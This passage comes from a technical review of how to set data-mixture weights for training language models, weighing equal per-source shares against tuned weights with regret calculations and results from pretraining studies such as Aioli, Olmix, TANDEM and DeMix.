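$$\tfrac{1}{2}h\operatorname{var}(\hat w) = \frac{\tau^2}{0.4^2\,h} \approx 15.6\,\tau^2.$$

At τ = 0.005 this is about 0.0004, a fifth of the regret of equal shares. At τ = 0.02 it is about 0.006, three times that of equal shares. The two are equal near τ = 0.011, where the noise in the measured difference (√2 × 0.011) is as large as the true difference of 0.016. In this example, tuning beats equal shares only if the effect of moving from 0.3 to 0.7 is larger than the noise in measuring it.

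The table varies the example.

| Setting | Noise per run (τ) | Regret of equal shares | Expected regret of tuned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.005 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |
| As above | 0.010 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 |
| As above | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 |
| Best share 0.7 instead of 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.0080 | 0.0063 |
| Half the curvature (*h* = 0.2) | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0031 |
| Runs at 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 |
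| Runs at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 |
| Four runs at each share | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 |

The further the best share is from one half, the larger the regret from equal shares, while the regret from tuning stays the same. Spreading the runs over a wider range of shares helps tuning as much as repeating them does, and it requires no additional runs, provided the loss is still roughly quadratic over that range.

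A flatter loss favors equal shares over tuning, as the row for curvature shows. Mistakes in the weights matter less when the loss is flat, but the best share is also harder to find, because the two runs differ by less while the noise stays the same. Halving the curvature halves the regret of equal shares and doubles that of tuning. For forecast weights, by contrast, the error added by estimating them doesn't depend on the curvature under the (*m* − 1)/*T* rule. When two forecasts are similar, past data give little information about the best weight, but the choice of weight also matters little, and the two effects cancel. They don't cancel for a team that has to infer weights from noisy training runs. Still, if the loss is very flat, the choice between equal and tuned shares matters little.

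Assuming that the curvature *h* is known makes tuning look better than it is. A team that doesn't know *h* has to estimate it from at least three runs, say at weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The estimate depends on the sum of the two outer losses minus twice the middle one, which has a true value of 0.016 here and noise of √6 τ. Even at τ = 0.005, where tuning looked so good, the fitted curve bends the wrong way about one time in ten and so has no minimum. At τ = 0.02 this happens more than a third of the time.

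### More sources need more runs

With many sources there are more effects to estimate, and Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, worked out how the error grows. They assume that each source has a fixed effect on a benchmark score, so that the score is a weighted sum of these effects. With *k* sources, *m* proxy runs and run noise of variance σ², the most informative plan is to train each proxy model on one source alone. Each effect is then the average of *m*/*k* runs and has variance σ²*k*/*m*. Added up over all sources, the squared error is

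$$\frac{\sigma^2 k^2}{m},$$

and no other choice of mixtures can do better. If the number of sources doubles, the team needs twice as many runs to estimate each effect equally well.

Experiments agree with this scaling. Chen, Murray and colleagues tuned mixtures of 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics with different numbers of proxy runs. The shortfall from the best mixture they had found depended on the ratio of runs to sources, and was close to zero from about 3(*k* + 1) runs upwards, which is 75 runs for 24 sources. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave tuning methods the equivalent of up to ten full training runs for mixtures of up to seven sources. The same rule gives 24 runs for seven sources. They suspect that their budget was too small for the methods that fit a formula to separate runs when there are many sources.

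Where the proxy runs lie matters as much as how many there are. Teams rarely train proxy models on a single source, because a small source would then repeat too often in the full run. They usually draw random mixtures around the natural distribution. Baniecki and colleagues instead filled a randomly chosen set of sources up to a cap and left out the rest. They compared the two plans on web text split into 288 sources by topic and format, with 1,024 proxy runs for each plan. The caps rule out most mixtures far from the natural one, so the conventional runs had to stay close to it, and their losses on one benchmark varied only a fifth as much as those under the new plan. Formulas fitted to the conventional runs ranked unseen mixtures poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.39. The new plan gave a better fit with half as many runs. Keeping the runs close to the natural mixture has the same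 effect as moving the runs in the example from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.45 and 0.55.

Splitting the data into more sources adds error, but it also raises the possible gain by letting a team separate useful text from useless text. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, models with about a billion parameters scored roughly 54 per cent when trained on the natural mixture. LinMix raised this to 56.8 per cent with 24 sources and to 61.5 per cent with 288. RegMix, an earlier method that relies on conventional runs, reached 56.3 per cent with 24 sources but only 54.7 per cent with 288. These are single training runs, and the proxy models for the 288 sources were larger and more numerous. Even so, the finer split helped only LinMix, the method that could estimate the sources' effects well. Splitting alignment data more finely would probably also raise both the error and the possible gain, and few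 teams can devote a thousand runs to estimating the weights.

### The variance of training on few examples

Fixed weights avoid errors in tuning, but a large weight on a small source still makes the training loss noisier, as the bound of Salmani and colleagues implies. A classic result from learning theory shows how this affects the trained model. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that answer yes or no. A learner picks the classifier with the lowest weighted error on several sources, and then has to perform well on a target distribution. Let $\beta_j = n_j/N$ be source *j*'s share of all examples. With high probability,

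$$\text{target error} \le \text{best target error} + c\,\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{\beta_j}}\;\sqrt{\frac{v \log N}{N}} + \sum_j w_j\,(2\lambda_j + D_j).$$

The best target error is the lowest that any available classifier could reach, and *c* depends on the required probability. The VC dimension *v* measures how flexible the classifiers are. $D_j$ measures how much the inputs of source *j* differ from those of the target, and $\lambda_j$ is the lowest combined error a single classifier could have on both.

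The middle term is the sampling error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum inside the first root is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if every weight matches the source's share of the examples. Pooling therefore minimises the sampling term. For the sources of 60,000, 10,000 and 2,000 examples, equal shares give

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{\beta_j} = \frac{72{,}000}{9}\left(\frac{1}{60{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{2{,}000}\right) \approx 4.93,$$

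so the sampling term is √4.93, or about 2.2 times, as large as with pooling. Sampling at temperature 2 is much cheaper. It raises the term by only 19 per cent, although it gives the safety set four times its pooled share.

This weakens the analogy with forecasting, where the plain average is the combination with the least variance if all the forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are independent. A forecast corresponds to a single training example, not a whole source. If the examples are equally informative, the average with the least variance pools them and weights each one equally. Equal weighting per source is a deliberate departure from that average.

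The last term in the bound justifies such departures because it penalises weight on sources that differ from the target. *Theoretical Guarantees of Transfer Learning* (2018) dismisses a closely related bound as showing little more than that the weights should be close to the sizes. That is true of the sampling term alone, but the two terms together can favour a very different mixture. Ben-David and colleagues show this for two sources, one of which comes from the target. Pooling is best if the other source is no different from the target. Otherwise, the target data should count for more than their share, and beyond a certain number of target examples the other source should get no weight, however large it is.

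Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their error bound by sorting Amazon reviews into positive and negative ones, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as the second source. With values close to those in their experiments, the other reviews become useless once there are about 3,130 clothing reviews. For 2,000 clothing reviews and 60,000 others, their formula gives a best weight on clothing of 0.26, far from both the 0.03 given by pooling and the 0.50 given by equal shares. In the experiments, the measured error changed with the weight in much the same way as the bound did, and the weight that minimised the bound also gave a low test error. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's numerical value was uninformative with so little data. It would be even less informative for language models, which are far more flexible than these classifiers, so only the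 bound's shape carries over.

A later paper, *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), derives a bound with the same trade-off between sample size and distance from the target, and *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation* (2023) chooses weights by minimising a bound of this type. Minimising such a bound requires no proxy runs, but it does require an estimate of each source's distance from the target, which has its own error.

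The number of examples is also an imperfect measure of how much information a source provides. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in regression with unequally noisy sources, a setting Salmani and colleagues also studied, each source contributes information in proportion to $n_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $n_i$ is its number of examples and $\sigma_i^2$ is its noise variance. If the 60,000 chat examples had 30 times the noise variance of the 2,000 safety examples, and the inputs were equally varied, the two sources would carry the same information and should get equal weight. Equal weighting therefore makes statistical sense if a source's noise variance is proportional to its number of examples. Hand-checked alignment data may well be cleaner than logs of user conversations, but a 30-fold difference in noise variance seems unlikely.

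The regret formula doesn't need a separate term for any of this. $L(w)$ is the loss of models trained on the data the team has, so the best weights, $w^*$, already account for small samples. This pulls $w^*$ towards the pooled shares, and away from equal weights if the sources differ greatly in size.

### Where data sources differ from forecasts

Two assumptions make weights easy to study in forecast combination. The combined forecast is a weighted sum of the individual ones, and, as Wang and colleagues make explicit in their review, the forecasts come from "separate and non-interfering" models. A record of 100 past quarters is therefore enough to calculate how any set of weights would have performed, without new forecasts. Data weights affect the model through training, so a training run measures the loss of only one mixture. To learn how another mixture would have performed, the team has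 to train another model or rely on a formula to predict the result.

*MixMin* (2025) identifies a case in which this difference shrinks. If a class of models can closely approximate the ideal predictor for every mixture, the best data weights are close to the best weights for averaging the predictions of models trained separately on each source. Fine-tuning on alignment data is far from that case. Many alignment prompts occur in only one source, and an ideal model with unlimited data would learn the right reply to a dangerous request from any positive share of safety examples. The share matters because data and training are limited and the model must handle prompts that appear in no source.

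A forecast also stays the same whatever its weight, but giving a dataset more weight can mean repeating its examples, and the model learns less from each repeat. If code is 5 per cent of the available data and a team wants it to be 40 per cent of a training run as large as all that data, the model must see each code example eight times. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore limited their mixtures to four passes over any source. Equal shares in the three-source example would require twelve passes over the safety set.

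Sources also affect one another. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe this with a matrix *A*, whose entry $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on source *j* lowers the loss on source *i*:

$$L_i(w) = c_i + b_i \exp\Big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_j\Big).$$

For seven sources, the matrix has 49 entries. Forecasters also have to estimate error covariances, but each new outcome adds information about all of them at once. Interactions can also make mixing more valuable. In the regression model of Wu and colleagues, adding a second source can, under some conditions, make the target error fall at a faster rate than with either source alone, and small language models behaved similarly.

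Much of the case for simple averages came from the similarity of screened forecasts, whereas teams choose alignment data sources because they differ. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, the other sources did not make up for missing safety data. This suggests that the best weights could be further from equal than in forecasting, and that the loss could rise faster as weights move away from the best ones, both of which would favour tuning.

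#### Errors that more runs do not fix

The formula ½tr(*HV*) assumes that tuned weights are right on average. If they miss by *b* on average, the expected regret becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{tuned}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(HV) + \tfrac{1}{2}b^\top H b,$$

and more runs reduce only the first term. Suppose that in the two-source example the best share is 0.6 for the full model but 0.45 for the small proxy models. A team with perfect measurements would choose 0.45 and have a regret of 0.0045, more than twice that of equal shares.

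Small proxy models misjudge mixtures. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained proxy models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for proxy models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with one million. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), tiny proxy models tend to be inaccurate on harder skills such as mathematics and code because they are undertrained. Those skills matter more in alignment data than in general web text.

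Short runs cause a similar bias. Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted the formula above to full-length runs on seven sources, and the resulting mixture gave an average perplexity of 28.1 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). When they fitted it to shortened runs that together used at most half the compute of one full run, the perplexity rose to 37.7. Equal shares gave 26.4. Shortened runs are also noisier, so bias may not explain the whole increase.

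The choice of formula can matter just as much. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' experiments, two methods used the same 512 proxy runs to find a data mixture meant to raise a four-billion-parameter model's score on the mathematics test GSM8K. With the untuned natural mixture, the model scored 21.4 per cent. RegMix, which predicts performance with decision trees, lowered the score to 13.5 per cent, while a method based on an exponential formula raised it to 29.4 per cent. Because both methods used the same proxy runs, a team could not have told from the number of runs or the compute they used that RegMix would do worse.

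Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated weights towards a default, limits the damage from both noise and bias, but how well it works depends on how good the default is. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best one in the full-sized model, and that pulling the weights part of the way back towards the natural distribution gave better results.

#### Whose loss counts

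The best data mixture for a language model depends on which tests are included in $L(w)$ and how much each counts, and someone has to choose both. Forecasters, by contrast, can eventually compare their forecasts with a published outcome, such as quarterly growth. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) computes a separate best mixture for each set of priorities, such as a balanced profile or one specialised in mathematics. In Baniecki and colleagues' mixtures, the share of mathematics and code likewise fell when the goal was commonsense reasoning, and the share of mathematics and science rose when the goal was GSM8K.

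In alignment the disagreement may be about values. Suppose source A teaches helpfulness and source B teaches caution. The loss on helpfulness tests is lowest when A's share is 0.8, the loss on safety tests is lowest when it is 0.4, and both losses have a curvature of 0.4. For a team that weights the two losses equally, the best share is 0.6, as in the earlier example, and equal shares raise the combined loss by 0.002. For colleagues who give safety three times as much weight, the best share is 0.5, so equal shares are already optimal and any error in tuning makes the model worse.

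## Do learned pretraining mixtures beat a uniform mixture?

Most of the controlled evidence on mixture weights comes from pretraining, where researchers can train the same small model many times and change only the mixture. Whether learned mixtures do better depends heavily on the baseline. Most methods have outperformed equal-per-source sampling on some sets of sources and underperformed it on others, and the gains were small when data were plentiful. The large reported gains mostly come from comparisons with size-proportional or hand-made mixtures, or from settings where equal shares meant repeating small sources several times during training.

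### How the methods set weights

Some methods fit a formula to proxy runs. Data Mixing Laws fits an exponential curve to each source's loss, which takes at least *k* + 1 runs for *k* sources. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), BiMix extends this approach to the joint effect of the sources' shares and the amount of data.

RegMix replaces the formula with a general-purpose regression. As Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *REGMIX-D*, it predicts the final validation loss for a large set of candidate mixtures and searches for the lowest. The original version used 512 proxy runs for 17 sources. Its decision trees assume no particular curve, so they are flexible but need more runs.

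Other methods adjust the weights while a model trains. DoReMi first trains a reference model on equal shares. It then trains a proxy model and, at each step, gives more weight to sources on which the proxy still does worse than the reference:

$$w_j^{t+1} \propto w_j^{t}\,\exp\big(\eta \max\{L_j^{\text{proxy}} - L_j^{\text{ref}},\, 0\}\big),$$

where η sets the step size. With η = 1, two equally weighted sources and shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.1, the shares become 0.55 and 0.45. Over many steps the weight moves to whichever source is furthest behind, so DoReMi tries to limit the worst shortfall and not the average loss. The final model trains on the average of the shares over the proxy run.

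DoGE uses gradients instead of shortfalls:

$$w_j^{t+1} \propto w_j^{t}\,\exp\Big(\eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_j,\ \textstyle\sum_i \nabla L_i^{\text{val}}\big\rangle\Big).$$

The inner product is large when a training step on source *j* would lower the validation loss across all the sources. Skill-It measures such effects in advance by training one model on each source alone and recording how far the loss on every source falls. It then gives more weight to sources that reduce the losses that are still high.

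These rules also contain untuned choices. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reimplemented several methods on one corpus and had to train three versions of DoReMi, based on equal, size-proportional and hand-made weights. It also found that the formula behind Online Data Mixing, another adaptive method, drifts towards equal shares during training, regardless of the data.

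### Six sets of sources

Chen, Hu and colleagues compared these methods with equal-per-source sampling, which they call stratified sampling. They trained 160-million-parameter models on SlimPajama, a public corpus with seven sources. They tested three pairs of sources, two sets of three, and all seven together. Each method could use up to ten extra full-length training runs to find its weights. They scored the models by average test perplexity, weighting every source equally. Results are averages over five random seeds, or three for all seven sources.

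The table shows the perplexity with equal shares and the change under each method, so negative numbers are improvements. Grid search tries about ten mixtures and keeps the best.

| Sources | Equal shares | Grid search | Mixing law | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.53 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | −0.41 | −0.11 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
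| Books, StackExchange | 47.19 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.11 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| All seven | 26.43 | +0.49 | +1.64 | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |
| Average | 33.81 | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +2.00 | +0.55 | −0.27 |
| Wins out of six | | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

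Every earlier method lost to equal shares at least once. Skill-It lost only on GitHub and C4, while DoGE won only on Books and StackExchange. Some losses were much larger than any win. DoReMi raised perplexity by 15 and 17 per cent in its two worst results, whereas no method lowered it by more than 2.5 per cent. Aioli, the new method that Chen, Hu and colleagues propose, had an average gain barely larger than Skill-It's, but it beat equal shares in all six comparisons and needed no extra runs.

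Equal shares do so well here partly because the test counts every source equally. *TANDEM* (2026), which proposes another mixing method, proves that equal shares are an optimal solution if each source's validation loss equals its training loss, because training on equal shares then minimises the same sum that the test measures. By the same argument, if the test counted code twice, the best mixture would contain twice as much code. The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum, but real training stops earlier, so tuning can still help somewhat. Grid search gained 0.65 on Books and StackExchange by giving StackExchange 70 per cent of the draws.

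Equal shares lose this advantage when the test data come from a source outside the training mixture. Chen, Hu and colleagues also trained on ArXiv, Books and GitHub but tested only on StackExchange. Equal shares gave a perplexity of 39.6, and every tuning method they tried lowered it, by 4.0 to 7.6 points. DoGE, which had the fewest wins in the main comparison, lowered it the most, and Aioli lowered it the least. An alignment team that cares about requests unlike any of its sources is arguably closer to this situation than to the main comparison.

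The model trained on equal shares also had the lowest average score, 0.305, on eight standard question-answering and language tests. The mixing law's model had the highest, 0.333, although its mixture left out three of the seven sources. Across the methods, lower perplexity was associated with worse scores. But most of the spread comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the equal-share model scored 0.394, worse than guessing. Without BoolQ, all seven averages lie between 0.291 and 0.298. Models this small are not enough to determine which mixture produces the more useful model.

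### Why the earlier methods missed

Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE look very different, but Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that all three amount to the same assumption about training. Over a short stretch, the loss on source *i* falls in proportion to the shares:

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^{t} - \sum_j A_{ij}^{t}\,w_j^{t}.$$

As before, $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on source $j$ helps with source $i$. The sum of column $j$ is the total benefit of source $j$, and each method raises the shares of sources with large totals. The methods differ in how they fill in the matrix. DoReMi uses a diagonal matrix, so it treats each source as helping only itself.

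A method of this kind can fail because the linear form is wrong or because the values in its matrix are inaccurate. To find out which, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained models on many mixtures and found the matrix that best fit the results. The linear form explained about 95 per cent of the variation in loss, and the exponential form used in Data Mixing Laws explained 99 per cent. The matrices that the three methods used were often far from the best-fitting ones. A method tended to do better against equal shares when its matrix was more accurate, and accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in performance.

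Much of the failure was therefore systematic error and not sampling noise. DoReMi's treatment of GitHub is the clearest case. In the run for which Chen, Hu and colleagues list the shares, it gave GitHub 86 per cent of the draws when the only other source was C4, a large web corpus, whereas grid search chose 30 per cent. With CommonCrawl and Wikipedia as the other sources, GitHub still got 71 per cent. *TANDEM* repeats the experiment with all seven sources, using the shares DoReMi had found, and reports that perplexity fell from 6.7 to 5.8 on GitHub but rose from 66 to 83 on C4 and from 63 to 80 on books. Running DoReMi again with new seeds would not fix this, because the error is in the bias term of the regret, which repetition does not change. However, DoReMi was not designed to minimise average loss.

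Chen, Hu and colleagues left the mixing law out of the diagnosis because it fits its parameters to full training runs, so those parameters differ from the best ones only through estimation error. With seven sources, each curve has eight free parameters, and ten runs are barely enough to estimate them. The mixing law's loss of 1.64 on the full set looks much like the failure of forecasters' regressions with 13 forecasts and 22 observations.

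Aioli keeps the linear form and measures the matrix during the final training run, which it divides into 20 rounds. At the start of each round, the model trains for short, interleaved intervals on test mixtures, each weighted towards one source, and the method records how every validation loss changes. It then solves a set of linear equations to get the matrix, which determines the shares for the rest of the round. A simplified version that ignored effects between sources also won all six comparisons, with an average gain of 0.23, so DoReMi's diagonal matrix was probably not its main weakness. Measuring the effects directly, instead of inferring them from shortfalls, seems to matter more.

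Over a full training run, Aioli used nearly equal amounts of each source. In the setting with all seven sources, its average shares ranged from 0.140 to 0.144, compared with an equal share of 0.143. In the other five settings, no source's average share differed from an equal one by more than six percentage points. Aioli varies the shares during training, and its gains presumably come from that variation.

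The claim that Aioli needs no extra runs also needs qualifying, because Chen, Hu and colleagues chose the step size and two other settings separately for different experiments, and trying several values takes runs. For two of the six sets of sources, they varied these settings one at a time. Aioli beat equal shares every time, but its gain on ArXiv and StackExchange ranged from 0.003 to 0.28.

### Weights from shortened runs

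Few developers of large models have the compute for ten full-length training runs just to tune the mixture. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a total tuning budget of half a training run. Grid search and the mixing law each needed ten runs, so each run was a twentieth of the full length, while DoGE could use a single half-length run.

The five earlier methods beat equal shares in 17 of 30 comparisons with the larger budget but in only 11 with the smaller one. With the smaller budget, all five did worse than equal shares on the full set of seven sources and on the set of CommonCrawl, GitHub and Wikipedia. DoGE's perplexity on the full set rose from 27.4 to 32.3, and the mixing law's rose even more.

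Switching to Aioli after an initial phase with the learned shares improved 28 of the 30 results, by 1.2 points on average. Most of the combined runs then also beat equal shares. However, Aioli starts from equal shares when it takes over, so it immediately discards most of what the other method learned. For grid search and the mixing law, the learned shares were used for only the first twentieth of training. These results support adjusting the weights during training, but they also show how little useful information the shortened runs provided.

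### Large gains over size-proportional weights

The strongest evidence for tuning comes from *Olmix*, the framework that Chen, Murray and colleagues developed for pretraining Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmix* follows the same general plan as RegMix but tests each choice separately. For *m* sources, about 3(*m* + 1) proxy runs were enough.

The number of runs also affects which formula works best. With 25 proxy runs for 24 web topics, BiMix's formula predicted new mixtures most accurately. With 75 or more, the exponential law was the most accurate, and RegMix's decision trees were still less accurate than it at 118. Chen, Murray and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier papers, which used anything from 4 to 512 runs, each found strong support for a different formula.

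Fitting a separate curve to each of the 52 tests worked better than fitting one curve to their average. The final step is then to find the shares that minimise

$$\frac{1}{52}\sum_{i=1}^{52}\hat f_i(w) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(w\,\|\,w_{\text{nat}}\big).$$

Here $\hat f_i(w)$ is the predicted loss on test *i*, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the shares are from the natural distribution, $w_{\text{nat}}$. Setting λ = 0 minimises predicted loss alone, but billion-parameter models did best with λ = 0.05, the strongest penalty tested. The predictions contain errors from fitting the curves and from extrapolating to a larger model, and an exact search for the minimum tends to find mixtures where those errors make the predicted loss too low.

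Chen, Murray and colleagues then tested the framework on their sequence of five updates, which took the data from 24 web topics to 64 groups. They added code, then mathematics, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They then revised one collection of scientific papers, removed a different source, and split the revised collection by topic. Recomputing every weight after every change took 832 proxy runs. Their alternative, mixture reuse, uses less compute because it freezes the relative weights of sources that have not changed. For example, if three sources have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and a new one arrives, the method treats the old three as a single source and learns only how to divide the draws between them and the new one. If it assigns 0.4 to the old sources and 0.6 to the new one, the four shares become 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

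| Method | Proxy runs | Gain over natural distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute all weights, large budget | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse all unchanged weights | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse most unchanged weights | 272 | 12.0% |
| Recompute all weights, small budget | about the same as reuse | 10.8% |

The gains are measured by average loss on the 52 tests, for billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The best reused mixture matched the natural distribution's final performance in about a third of the training steps. With similar compute, estimating fewer weights gave a better mixture than estimating all of them, as the forecasting results would lead us to expect.

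None of this refutes equal weighting per source, because the baseline weights sources by size. Web text dominates this natural distribution, while many of the tests concern mathematics and code. Equal shares for the 64 groups would give 23 per cent of the draws to the 15 programming languages and 33 per cent to the 21 topics of scientific papers. Such a mixture might well beat the natural distribution too, or it might do worse by repeating small sources too often, but the comparison did not include one. The result would also depend on how the researchers had divided the data. If the scientific papers had been one group instead of 21, their share would have been about 2 per cent instead of 33.

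Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tuned mixture in commercial use, again without an equal baseline. The company, which builds coding models, trained about 60 proxy models on different mixtures of more than 50 data groups and penalised distance from a mixture its staff had designed by hand. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model and 1.5 trillion tokens, the tuned mixture scored higher than the hand-made one by 41 per cent on GSM8K and, on two coding tests, by 43 per cent on HumanEval+ and 39 per cent on LiveCodeBench, which was not used in the tuning. Scores on four commonsense tests fell by 1 to 7 per cent, which fits the priorities Poolside had set. By the Olmix rule, 50 groups would need about 153 proxy runs, so staying near a good hand-made mixture may have mattered a great deal.

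### Direct comparisons with uniform mixtures

Two papers from 2026 again include uniform mixtures in their comparisons. *TANDEM* tests whether equal shares remain competitive when small sources run out. Its method trains two copies of a model, one of which is also trained on held-out data, and gives more weight to the sources where the extra data help most. The first test uses six billion tokens of SlimPajama, enough that no source repeats. The second uses a 300-million-token sample with the same proportions. The table gives average perplexity.

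| Setting | Equal shares | DoReMi | DoGE | Skill-It | Aioli | TANDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data, 160M parameters | 25.74 | 28.32 | 26.60 | 25.87 | 25.66 | 25.43 |
| Scarce data, 160M | 31.53 | 36.91 | 30.10 | 29.24 | 30.67 | 28.07 |
| Scarce data, 410M | 29.59 | 54.61 | 27.45 | 27.70 | 28.79 | 25.00 |
| Scarce data, 1B | 29.91 | 56.53 | not run | 27.15 | 28.07 | 24.35 |

With plentiful data, the best method improved on equal shares by only 1.2 per cent. The "Aioli" result in that row comes from a model trained on Aioli's reported average shares, which were nearly equal, so its lead of 0.08 is probably due to chance.

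With scarce data, every method except DoReMi beat equal shares, the best by 11 per cent. This is because equal weighting takes a seventh of about 330 million draws, or 47 million tokens, from each source. StackExchange, which makes up 2.8 per cent of the sample, has only 8.4 million tokens, so the model trains on it between five and six times, while more than half of the web text goes unused. TANDEM's weights gave StackExchange 11.5 per cent, four times its natural share but less than the 14.3 per cent it would get under equal weighting. The five small sources together got 44 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the natural distribution and 71 per cent under equal shares. The best mixture lay between the two simple rules, but *TANDEM* did not include a size-proportional baseline in these comparisons, so they do not show which rule came closer to it in performance.

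The other comparison appears in *Decouple Searching from Training*, which presents DeMix. This method trains one model per source and averages their parameters, weighted by each source's share of the candidate mixture, instead of training a proxy for every mixture. Each new proxy then takes almost no compute. The tests use seven data categories and a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained 96 reference models on random mixtures, then judged each mixture by where a model trained on it would rank among them on general, coding and mathematics tests. The last two columns average the three ranks, and lower is better.

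| Mixture | General score (1.7B) | Code (1.7B) | Mathematics (1.7B) | Mean rank, 1.7B | Mean rank, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 59.0 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| Hand-made | 58.1 | 24.6 | 14.2 | 42.3 | 39.7 |
| RegMix, 112 proxies × 2bn tokens | 58.7 | 19.1 | 14.8 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| RegMix, 56 proxies × 8bn tokens | 59.2 | 20.1 | 11.6 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| DeMix, 224 merged proxies | 58.8 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

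By rank, RegMix with short proxy runs did no better than the uniform mixture at 1.7 billion parameters and only slightly better at 8 billion. It clearly beat the uniform mixture only with longer proxy runs and twice the total budget. DeMix did better still, though its rank worsened from 24.0 to 27.7 when the number of merged proxies doubled to 448. The researchers suspect the search had begun to fit noise.

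Ranks can mislead, however, because the general scores hardly vary between mixtures. The uniform mixture ranks 9th on the general tests and DeMix's ranks 46th, but their scores differ by only a quarter of a point. In mathematics, the uniform mixture scores six points lower than DeMix's. A plain average of the three scores would put the uniform mixture last among all those tested at 1.7 billion parameters, and the hand-made one about level with the best-ranked DeMix mixture. On that measure, even short proxy runs improved on uniform weighting, but so did a guess by someone who knew that code and mathematics needed more weight.

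### What scale changes

Chen, Hu and colleagues got much the same results at 1.4 billion parameters as at 160 million. Aioli beat equal shares on both sets of sources they tried, by 0.28 and 0.40, and DoGE lost on both. Those models had plenty of data. Model size matters more when small sources must be repeated. In the *TANDEM* experiments with scarce data, the gain over equal shares grew from 11 per cent at 160 million parameters to 19 per cent at a billion. With equal shares, the billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 410-million-parameter one. Larger models memorise repeated text more easily, so equal shares hurt them more by ignoring how much data each source has.

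A learned mixture's advantage on hard skills can also grow with model size. In mathematics, DeMix's lead over the uniform mixture grew from 6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 11 points at 8 billion, with the same two mixtures at both sizes.

Scale also affects the tuned weights through the size of the proxy models, and studies disagree on how small a proxy can be. RegMix and *REGMIX-D* report good results with one million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues found almost no benefit from proxies 120 times larger. But one-million-parameter proxies ranked mixtures poorly in the *Olmix* experiments. Chen, Murray and colleagues found from RegMix's public code that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also worked well in their own tests. Zhao and colleagues also tuned for a single validation loss on web text, which is an easier target than a range of tests that includes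 mathematics and code.

A proxy that ranks mixtures well overall may still fail to pick out the best ones. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, proxies trained on two billion tokens each had an average rank correlation of 0.53 with the 96 reference models, but only 0.20 among the best quarter of the mixtures. Training each proxy on 12 billion tokens raised these figures to 0.82 and 0.57, but took six times as much compute.

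Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, identify one reason weights tuned on short runs fail in full-length runs. They mixed a small, high-quality source (about 120 million tokens from Wikipedia or from biomedical abstracts) with web text that never ran out, and tested the models only on the high-quality kind. A short run can take most of its text from the small source without repeating it much. At the same share, a run 16 times as long repeats that source 16 times as often. The best share of high-quality data therefore falls as training gets longer, and the share that works best in a short run is far too high for a long one.

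Their remedy is to shrink the data along with the run. If a full run draws *T* tokens, a share *h* of them from a source with *n* tokens, it repeats that source *Th*/*n* times. A proxy run with *T*/16 draws from a sixteenth of the source repeats it

$$\frac{(T/16)\,h}{n/16} = \frac{Th}{n}$$

times, exactly as often as the full run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share in an ordinary short run missed the best share in the full run by 0.85 with Wikipedia text and 0.70 with biomedical abstracts. With matched repetition, the misses were 0.10 and 0.15.

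The remedy doesn't always help. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the matched runs had larger errors than the ordinary ones. A team can also extrapolate the trend from ordinary runs at two different lengths, which together use 19 per cent of the full run's tokens. For the largest model with Wikipedia text, this gave an error of 0.09, about the same as that of a single matched run, which used a third as many tokens.

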